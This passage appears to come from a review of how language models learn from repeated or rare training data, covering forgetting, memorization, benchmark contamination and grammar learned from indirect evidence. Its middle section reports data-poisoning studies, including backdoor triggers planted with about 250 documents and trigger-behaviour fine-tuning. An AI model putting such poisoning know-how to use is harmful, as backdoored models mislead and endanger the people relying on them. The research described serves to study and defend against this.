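where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay, which sets the strength of the shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the old update, and 100,000 steps remove about 95%. In their experiments, models forgot faster than this shrinking alone would cause, and they forgot even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training by the end, and that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%. Early data can still matter indirectly, since it affects the path that the rest of training takes.

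### The gap between exposures

Suppose that one exposure raises the natural logarithm of an answer's probability by g = 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 1.65. Suppose also that the decay constant is 0.25 and that the gain starts to fade after one step, so that nothing is left after 10,000 steps. If the gains from separate exposures simply add up, the total that remains just before the next exposure is

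$$G(s)=g\sum_{k\,:\,ks<10{,}000}\bigl(1-0.25\log_{10}(ks)\bigr)$$

where s is the number of steps between exposures. With a gap of 100 steps, half of the first gain is left when the second exposure arrives, and the total climbs until it levels off at about 5.25. An answer that started with a probability of 0.1% ends up at about 19%. With a gap of 1,000 steps, only a quarter of each gain is left when the next exposure arrives. The total levels off at 0.43, and the answer's probability stays near 0.15% however long training lasts. A gap ten times as long makes the accumulated gain about twelve times smaller. With a gap of 10,000 steps, nothing accumulates at all.

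Chang and colleagues argue that real facts have such a limit, which they call the learnability threshold. If a fact comes up less often than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They propose that this is why models struggle with rare facts. Taken literally, a limit of 105 billion tokens would mean that a fact spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens must appear more than about 140 times for the model to make any lasting progress on it.

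That figure is only a rough guide. Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from their fitted values and probably varies with the kind of fact and the number of related facts in the corpus. The argument also holds only if forgetting is complete. If a small part of each gain survived indefinitely, enough exposures would teach the fact however far apart they were. Bordt and colleagues found that whether forgetting is complete depends on the later training data. The effect of test questions seen earlier in training on a model's accuracy vanished when it then trained on new text, but some of their effect on its loss remained when it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

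Batch size also changes the limit. When Chang and colleagues made the batches 16 times smaller, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but they estimated that the model would completely forget copied sentences after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. A threshold from a small-batch experiment therefore needs adjustment before it can be applied to a large pretraining run.

Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but these gains generally faded faster, and by the end of the experiment both had produced similar improvements. Repeating identical text at close intervals also teaches a model the exact wording more than the fact it expresses. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason deduplication, the removal of repeated documents from a corpus, improves models.

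### Side effects after very few exposures

A text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions before the model has learned the text well. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also began to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

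Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over unfinished sentences on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its original text before training. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. Three exposures, spaced 20 steps apart, were enough to produce it.

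Three exposures is very few, but the conditions were favourable. Each batch contained only eight texts, so the inserted text made up an eighth of its batch, whereas in pretraining it would be a tiny fraction. The test also measured a change in probability, which is much easier to produce than a correct answer. Priming shows that a few exposures can disturb a model, but it is weak evidence of how many would teach it something useful.

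Priming can be reduced without preventing the model from learning the text. When Sun and colleagues added explanatory wording that made the keyword less surprising, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. They also tried discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memory of the text largely intact. They don't know why this second method works.

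Even one exposure to an example during fine-tuning can clearly lower a model's loss on it. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on a set of multiple-choice science questions for three passes. The loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 as soon as the second pass began and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the start of the third, with almost no improvement during either pass. They had expected a gradual decline and first suspected a software bug, but other developers had seen the same sudden drops with different code.

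Howard and Whitaker then varied the learning rate within each pass. In the second pass, the loss fell steeply on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate and rose again on those it had first seen at a low one. This pattern would be expected if the model remembered individual questions after seeing them once, but the evidence comes from a few informal runs. The memory also did not amount to a skill. On new questions the model became overconfident, which raised its loss, although in one run its accuracy kept improving.

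### When a model recites its training text

A small gain in probability is not enough for a model to recite a passage. The standard early measurements, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), showed that the amount of training text a model would reproduce grew with the logarithm of model size, the number of copies of the text, and prompt length. Each doubling of the copies therefore adds about the same amount. *Shared Path* (2025) found similar effects of size and prompt length in multilingual models. Given prompts of 135 tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced the next 15 tokens exactly for 0.32% of passages, and one with 13 billion did so for 1.56%.

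Text with many copies in an existing corpus may also be easier to predict, as stock phrases are, so counting copies doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem with a large injection experiment. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into some of the training sets, choosing at random which items would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus.

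One of their tests asked whether a model's loss reveals which passages it trained on. The score is the chance that a passage from the training data has a lower loss than a similar passage that the researchers left out, so 0.5 means no detectable memory and 1 means perfect separation. For models trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
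|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no effect on either model. The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar score, so the number of copies needed for verbatim memory depends on model size.

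The number of copies needed also depends on the test. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the loss measurably. The model began to recite such passages, continuing a 50-token prompt correctly for 100 tokens, only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did far worse when given only the person's name.

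Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. When shown the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When shown only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many versions. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording helps a model look up a person's details by name.

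The timing results match the decay that Chang and colleagues measured. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorized them better than when they were spread throughout training. The first run continued for 75 billion tokens after the insertions ended, and Chang and colleagues estimated that a model of that size completely forgets identical copies after about 40 to 60 billion. Wei and colleagues also found that models generally memorized the same number of copies less well when the training corpus was larger. They recommend that developers put sensitive material early in training and dilute it with more data.

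A model also has limited room for exact text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity with random data because it has no patterns that would help a model predict it. GPT-style models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on facts. On datasets too large to fit, the models memorized until they were full, then began to learn general patterns, and their memory of individual examples shrank.

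The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to its own small transformers, with random labels, and found only about 0.8. Even at the higher figure of 3.6, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold only about 29 billion bits. For a corpus of 500 billion tokens, that is 0.06 bits per token, a seventeenth of what it would take to record one coin toss per token. The model therefore can't store most of the corpus word for word, and repeated text is more likely to be in the part it does store.

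This strengthens the case for deduplication as a protection against recitation. In models like these, cutting 256 copies to one can make a passage that was certain to be detected almost undetectable. But deduplication is a poor way to keep a model from learning something, because it mainly removes copies and near-copies. If a corpus states a fact in 256 different ways, all of the statements may survive.

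### Repeated test questions

Repetition also matters for the benchmarks that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and because many are available online, they end up in training data. Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of this contamination by inserting questions with their correct answers from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They divided the questions into groups that appeared 0, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by a rule of thumb called the Chinchilla scaling law. Their accuracy was:

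| Model size | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four copies thus raised the two largest models' scores by about 16 percentage points. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points in the model with 774 million parameters. These gains take fewer copies than recitation does because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few alternatives.

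The gains shrink when the same copies are spread over a longer run. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, all the copies came early, and after five further Chinchilla amounts of new text, even 144 copies no longer made a difference. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment and also found strong forgetting, but the group of questions with 144 copies kept a small advantage, which the paper attributes to differences in difficulty between the groups.

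Forgetting also happens in larger models. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into OLMo-7B's training data, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps, 87% of that gain was gone. Chang and colleagues' line for the same model reaches zero at 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues measured accuracy while Chang and colleagues measured log probability, so the agreement is only approximate, but it makes the long extrapolation more believable.

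Since many recent models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount of data, a few stray copies from early in pretraining probably have little effect on their scores. Copies near the end of training or spread throughout it are more of a concern. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains when a question's repetitions were evenly spaced over the whole run, larger even than when they were concentrated at the end.

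Models can score higher on repeated questions without learning the task. When Wei and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, one copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy on them in three benchmarks, but performance on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly stayed the same. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the models did worse on reformatted versions of questions they had trained on than on questions they had never seen. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions scored no better than chance on the originals.

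If a developer doesn't publish the training data, outsiders have to detect contamination from the model's behaviour. A popular test is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models, using MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and recent problems from the American competition AIME. The test produced many false positives. When the models received 80% of an AIME problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, including some published after all seven models were released. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When the models received 60% of a problem or less, they completed none exactly.

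The test can also miss contamination. Anand cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them exactly. After DeepSeek fine-tuned that model into a reasoning model, it completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model could have lost the wording but kept some of the advantage of having seen the problems, though Anand notes that this is not proven. Completions were also a poor guide to exposure in Olmo 3. Anand searched a large web corpus and the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor for a 15-word piece from the middle of each problem. A looser version of the test, which accepts close matches, flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose piece appeared in the web corpus and 16 of the 163 whose piece appeared in neither source.

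## A fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data

Suppose that 250 documents are enough to teach something to a model that trains on ten billion tokens. Teaching the same thing to a model that trains on a trillion tokens would still take 250 documents if their number is what matters, but 25,000 if what matters is their share of the data. Two teams published large experiments on this in 2025, and their results seem to conflict.

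### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a very simple triggered behaviour, writing meaningless text after a certain phrase and normal text otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents demonstrating the behaviour through each training set, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

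The researchers tested each model by having it continue ordinary passages with and without the phrase, then comparing the perplexity of the two continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. When the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded. Training on 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, but no model learned the behaviour from 100.

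The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share about 22 times smaller. Comparing models of the same size gives stronger evidence against a fixed share. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents among 6 billion tokens (0.0028%) failed, while 250 documents among 24 billion tokens succeeded with a smaller share (0.0018%).

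When the behaviour appeared also depended on the number of documents the model had seen. In the runs with 500 documents, it appeared at all four model sizes about a quarter of the way through training, after roughly 125 documents. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published curves for the runs with 250 documents, in which the two largest models began to show the behaviour 55% to 60% of the way through, after about 140 to 150 documents. The smallest model was the slowest, at about 75%, and ended with roughly half the effect. Since learning generally started only after more than 100 documents, the runs with 100 documents probably ended just too early.

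Souly and colleagues then resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many examples the model had seen, although their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But the model needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch. When whole batches consisted of examples, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include the behaviour. In a large pretraining run, 250 scattered documents would nearly always fall into 250 different batches, so the number of such steps would equal the number of documents.

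Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and in each case 50 to 90 examples of the language switch were enough to make it work more than 80% of the time. They fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where n is the total number of examples and k is the number that show the behaviour. According to this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the k needed for a given success rate. Other formulas might fit equally well, and the count is far from a universal constant. In another series of runs, a learning rate 16 times higher cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

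### Knowledge below a critical share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found something very different for facts. They made up biographies in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's, varied the wording from one exposure to the next, mixed them with web text and trained Pythia models on the result. A model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the biographies. Its recall depended on their share of the mixture:

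| Share of biographies in the mixture | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the model learned almost nothing at a share of 20% or less. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, did no better than chance at shares up to 30% but recalled about 80% of the facts at 40%. These shares are far larger than those of Souly and colleagues, but they are spread across so many people that at 30% each of the 320,000 biographies makes up only about 0.0001% of the tokens.

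Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its answers were still no better than guesses. As the share fell, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew proportionally at first, then much faster below 40%. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted.

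The jump also appeared when the researchers held the share constant and varied model size. Models below a certain size recalled almost nothing, and somewhat larger ones recalled more than 60% of the facts. The loss showed the same jump, so scoring only complete answers did not cause it.

### Why a small change in share can cause a jump

A lack of capacity cannot explain these failures. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits of information, and a model with 70 million parameters could store 140 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Gu and colleagues argue that the model used its capacity for web text because that lowered its average loss more than storing the biographies would have.

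In this argument, a well-trained model makes the best possible use of a limited capacity of M bits. Let r be the fact dataset's share of the mixture, and p the frequency of each fact within that dataset. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss over the whole mixture by the same amount, rp, for every fact until the model has stored them all.

Web text is different because a model learns its most useful patterns first, and each further bit helps less. Loss on web text typically falls as a power of capacity,

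$$L_{\text{web}}(M)=C+A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text therefore lowers the average loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). The model starts to store facts only when rp is larger than this. For small shares, the critical share is approximately

$$r_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Suppose a model has a capacity of one million bits, α is 0.25, and the model's loss on web text is 1 bit per token above the minimum. One more bit of capacity would then lower the web loss by 0.25 millionths of a bit. The other dataset consists of 1,000 equally common facts of 10 bits each, so storing one bit of a fact lowers the loss on that dataset by a thousandth of a bit.

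If the facts make up 0.02% of the mixture, a bit of capacity used for them is worth 0.20 millionths. A bit used for web text is worth 0.25 millionths, so the model stores no facts. If the facts make up 0.03%, a bit used for them is worth 0.30 millionths, and the model begins to store them. This leaves less capacity for web text, which makes the next bit used for web text more valuable. But all 1,000 facts together need only 10,000 bits, or 1% of the capacity, so storing them raises the value for web text only to 0.253 millionths. That is still below 0.30 millionths, so the model stores all the facts. The change from none to all happens at a share of about 0.025%.

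Model size has the same effect. At a share of 0.02%, a model with a little over 20% more capacity would store every fact, because each additional bit of capacity improves its predictions of web text by less. A model with ten times the capacity would have a critical share of 0.0014%. If the dataset had 4,000 facts instead of 1,000, each would be a quarter as frequent, and the critical share would be four times as high.

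If this account is right, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a single fact should be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power α + 1. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the exponent should be 1.283. They then trained models of several sizes on biographies that differed widely in frequency and measured the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, so doubling a model's size cut the necessary frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

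The account also implies that a model may learn more when the developer discards part of a dataset. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million of them did no better than guessing. When the researchers kept only 720,000 and repeated them more often to fill the same share, the model learned about 71% of them. With 800,000, it learned about 2%. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers instead raised the frequency of key facts by adding very short restatements of them, while keeping the total share constant. The model learned four times as many facts when the restatements amounted to 10% of the original dataset's tokens, and twenty times as many when they amounted to 30%.

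These tests strongly support the idea that a fact needs a minimum frequency to be learned, but they are weaker evidence that competition for capacity is the whole reason. The same jump appeared in a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on only 1 billion tokens, which included 10,000 biographies. Those biographies contain about half a million bits, and the model could hold around 14 billion bits. Such a short run could hardly have filled the model, so how learning gets started probably matters too.

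### Can both results be right?

The two sets of experiments are easier to compare in the same units. Gu and colleagues' biographies average about 100 tokens, which makes it possible to work out how often each one appeared:

| Experiment | Exposures to each item | Exposures per billion tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720,000 biographies, 410M model | 89 | 2.8 | About 71% learned |
| 800,000 biographies, 410M model | 80 | 2.5 | About 2% learned |
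| 1.28 million biographies, 410M model, longer run | 200 | 1.6 | Nothing learned |
| Triggered behaviour, 600M model, half the Chinchilla amount | 100 | 17 | Failed |
| Triggered behaviour, 600M model, double the Chinchilla amount | 250 | 10 | Succeeded |
| Triggered behaviour, 13B model | 250 | 1.0 | Succeeded |

For the biographies, 200 exposures at a low frequency were not enough, but 89 at a higher frequency were. For the triggered behaviour, 100 exposures were not enough, but 250 were, even at a lower frequency. Both patterns make sense if a model needs a minimum number of exposures and a minimum frequency. Souly and colleagues' models may all have seen the documents at well above the minimum frequency, so only the number made a difference.

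Gu and colleagues' formula makes this plausible. In the 410-million-parameter model, the critical frequency was between 2.5 and 2.8 exposures per billion tokens. Extrapolating to 13 billion parameters with the measured exponent gives about 0.05, and the 250 documents appeared about 20 times as often as that. More generally, the critical frequency falls slightly faster than model size rises. If training data grows in proportion to model size, as in Souly and colleagues' main runs, a fixed number of documents that is frequent enough for a small model should also be frequent enough for a large one. But this calculation applies a rule for biographies to a triggered behaviour, and nobody has tested whether the rule holds there.

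Gu and colleagues' models had room for all the biographies, which is evidence against the simple explanation that a single association is easier to learn than thousands of facts because it takes up less space. In their theory, the critical frequency for one fact doesn't depend on how many other facts there are, so adding facts to a dataset with a fixed share of the training data makes learning harder only because each fact then appears less often.

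How much each stored bit improves the model's predictions may matter more. Knowing a person's birth city helps the model predict the few tokens that name the city, while a rule about what follows a trigger helps with every token after the trigger, possibly hundreds in one document. If the capacity argument is right, the model should therefore store the rule even when it appears much less often than the birth city. This is still conjecture, but it could be tested directly by teaching one model both kinds of material at the same frequencies, or by teaching a model thousands of separate triggers.

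Another possible explanation is the gap between exposures, since a model partly forgets each one before the next. Neither of two partial tests suggests that gaps are the main cause. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size by a factor of four, which changed the number of training steps between exposures but not the number of tokens, and recall hardly changed. In Souly and colleagues' runs, the gaps were half as long with 500 documents as with 250, yet the larger models began to show the behaviour after a similar number of documents.

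Neither test covered very long gaps between documents. Even in the largest model's training data, one of the 250 documents appeared about every billion tokens, whereas Chang and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 105 billion tokens to forget a copied sentence completely. Dilution weakened memory in Wei and colleagues' experiments, but their design can't show whether the lower share or the longer gaps caused this, because the two changed together.

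Some effects of training data grow gradually with its share of the total, with no obvious threshold. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model then predicted clean text. Perplexity rose by approximately Cε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes experiments with planted comments that favoured a particular answer. A model with 65 million parameters preferred that answer 55.3% of the time when trained without the comments, and 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% of the time when they made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. At a given share, the shift was roughly the same in larger models. Unlike a rule about a rare trigger, a general preference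 has to compete with other text on the same subject.

### When more data strengthens an effect

Adding other data can strengthen what a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned small language models on examples that connected a trigger with a behaviour. In one setting, 5,000 such examples alone had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 similar examples that had neither the trigger nor any connection to the behaviour, the model showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, and never without it. Training on only the original 5,000 for the same number of steps still had no effect, so the extra training time was not the cause.

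Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples help by providing contrast. If every example has both the trigger and a particular kind of task, the two predict the behaviour equally well. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the task, which is more prominent, so the trigger has no effect in ordinary conversation. The added examples contain the task without the behaviour, so the trigger becomes the better predictor. A simple regression model reproduces this pattern, but the researchers treat the explanation only as a hypothesis about what happens in a language model.

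The added data had to resemble the original examples; with general instructions instead, the effect in this setting disappeared. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the behaviour was most common when 30% were of the original kind and absent when all of them were. The model also needed about 500 examples of the original kind, even with 100,000 contrasting ones. At very low shares, the effect weakened again once the average batch contained less than one original example.

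This may help explain why extra data did so little harm in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A larger corpus dilutes the documents that contain the trigger, but it also gives the model more ordinary text to contrast them with. Nobody has tested this in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters and a small image classifier. Their results show that a developer can't always judge the effect of a set of documents by training a model on those documents alone.

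### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, a small fraction of what recent open-weight models use. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.0000028% of the tokens, and one would appear about every 60 billion tokens. That interval is more than half of Chang and colleagues' 105 billion tokens, so little of each document's effect might remain when the next one appeared.

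Recent models also train on far more data for their size. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens gets almost 100 times the Chinchilla amount. Gu and colleagues' formula no longer supports a fixed count in this case, because the critical frequency is constant for a given model size and the number of exposures needed to reach it therefore grows in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues varied the data for a given model size only fourfold in full pretraining runs. Their fine-tuning experiments covered a hundredfold range, but with at most 100,000 examples. The most informative next experiment would keep the model's size and the number of documents that teach the skill constant while increasing the rest of the data by a factor of 100 or more.

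The result is even weaker evidence about complex skills. Producing meaningless text and switching to German required no new ability, so the documents mainly taught the models when to do these things. Anthropic notes that earlier research found more complex behaviours harder to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether such behaviours need more documents.

Gu and colleagues tested two simple skills and found jumps with share and model size like those for facts. One skill was calculating the slope of a line between two points. Their model got 60% of new problems right after seeing fewer than 5% of the 99 million possible ones, so it had learned a procedure. The other was finding the largest of 30 numbers, where a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. That is up to 14 times the 250 documents needed for the triggered behaviour.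 But the model was tiny and the researchers did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, so the comparison does not establish how many more examples skills generally need than triggers.

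## Skills learned from few direct examples

A text that shows a skill is a direct example of it, and any other text that helps a model learn the skill is indirect evidence. When there is plenty of indirect evidence, a few direct examples may be enough. In the example of the invented calendar, a model that already divides well may need only the rule for converting dates. By contrast, if a person's birth city is drawn at random from 200 cities, a model can learn those log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits only from texts that link the person to the city.

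The clearest evidence for this comes from removal experiments in which researchers took out every direct example they could find.

### A construction that models learned without seeing it

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". The second form is rare, and it looks like a mistake because "a" usually goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied how models learn to accept it. They found 2,448 instances in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained some small transformers on the full corpus and others on a version without these instances, adding other text to keep the number of tokens the same.

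The test used about 2,000 instances that did not occur in the corpus. To pass an item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models that had seen no instances passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes that a guessing model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the four comparisons right. Picking one of the five phrases at random would succeed 20% of the time, and 47% is far above both figures.

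The search for instances might have missed some. To test whether this mattered, the researchers left 300 phrases with a scrambled word order, such as "five beautiful a days", in the training data. This made almost no difference to the results, so a few overlooked instances probably don't explain the 47%. In another run, they replaced all the real instances with more than 2,000 scrambled ones. The models then passed 37% of the items on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real one, presumably because the rest of the corpus supported only the real order.

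To find that support, Misra and Mahowald also removed related patterns from the corpus. One pattern treats a plural amount as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". It appeared in 62,744 utterances, about 26 times as many as the construction itself. Removing these utterances too lowered the probability the models gave to new instances of the construction by about 36.5% on average. Adjectives also follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do, and evening out these frequencies made the construction much less likely too. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars", which look more similar to the construction, had almost no effect.

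Related patterns mattered less when the training data still included direct examples. Models also learned more from the direct examples when these were varied. Misra and Mahowald split them into two halves of 1,224, one with a wider range of words than the other. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave new instances a higher probability, although variety in the numerals alone made little difference.

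### How far indirect evidence goes in grammar

Models can also learn other grammatical patterns without direct examples. In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed the examples of 15 patterns from a Wikipedia corpus, one pattern at a time, and found that this generally had only modest effects on how well models learned them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which other sentences teach models such patterns. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's predictions. For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples and picked the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

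Dai and colleagues then removed these sentences and trained new models. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further (median about 12) than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. One pattern requires a reflexive pronoun to match its subject even when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "the patients who sold the couch blamed themselves". The influential sentences for this pattern included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. When they ranked all the sentences together, direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000.

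The filters that set aside direct examples were imperfect, so some "indirect" sentences may have been direct. The losses were also largest for patterns the models had barely learned in the first place.

Removing direct examples did much more damage in a larger study. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without sentences that showed one of four patterns. They then tested whether each model preferred correct sentences to faulty ones, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the largest corpus were:

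| Pattern | Example | Full corpus | Without direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 75% | 50% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | 86% | 54% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | 59% | 45% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 98% | 91% |

Part of the difference may come from the choice of patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues picked patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples, such as sentences containing "himself" or "anymore". If a corpus has hardly any sentences that show how "himself" works, other text can't make up for them. The result for words that need a negative also depends on the scoring. A model trained on 1.3 billion tokens without direct examples got 87% right when scores were adjusted for sentence length, but 46% when they weren't. The researchers consider the higher figure an artefact,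 because the correct sentences in this test were longer.

Their study also complicates the contrast between skills and facts. They removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many other mentions of the rarer names. The share of facts that a model trained on Wikipedia got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the full text got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. The model trained on the reduced text missed 261 of these but still got the other 400 or so right. It also got some new ones right, partly because some wrong answers had disappeared from its training data. A model can guess some facts from related facts or from which answers are common in general, so facts too can have indirect evidence, although a randomly chosen birth city has none.

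Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Oba and colleagues inserted made-up words into training text. The models learned how to use a word from sentences that showed the pattern directly, but not from sentences that gave only indirect evidence of it. A model may therefore extend a pattern to new combinations of familiar words more easily than it works out how to use an unfamiliar word.

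A test early in training could suggest that a model needs to see each phrase to handle its grammar, when it would soon manage without. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) followed models with 35 to 130 million parameters through the first 2,000 steps of pretraining. They divided grammar questions by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammar patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. A sixth showed no delay.

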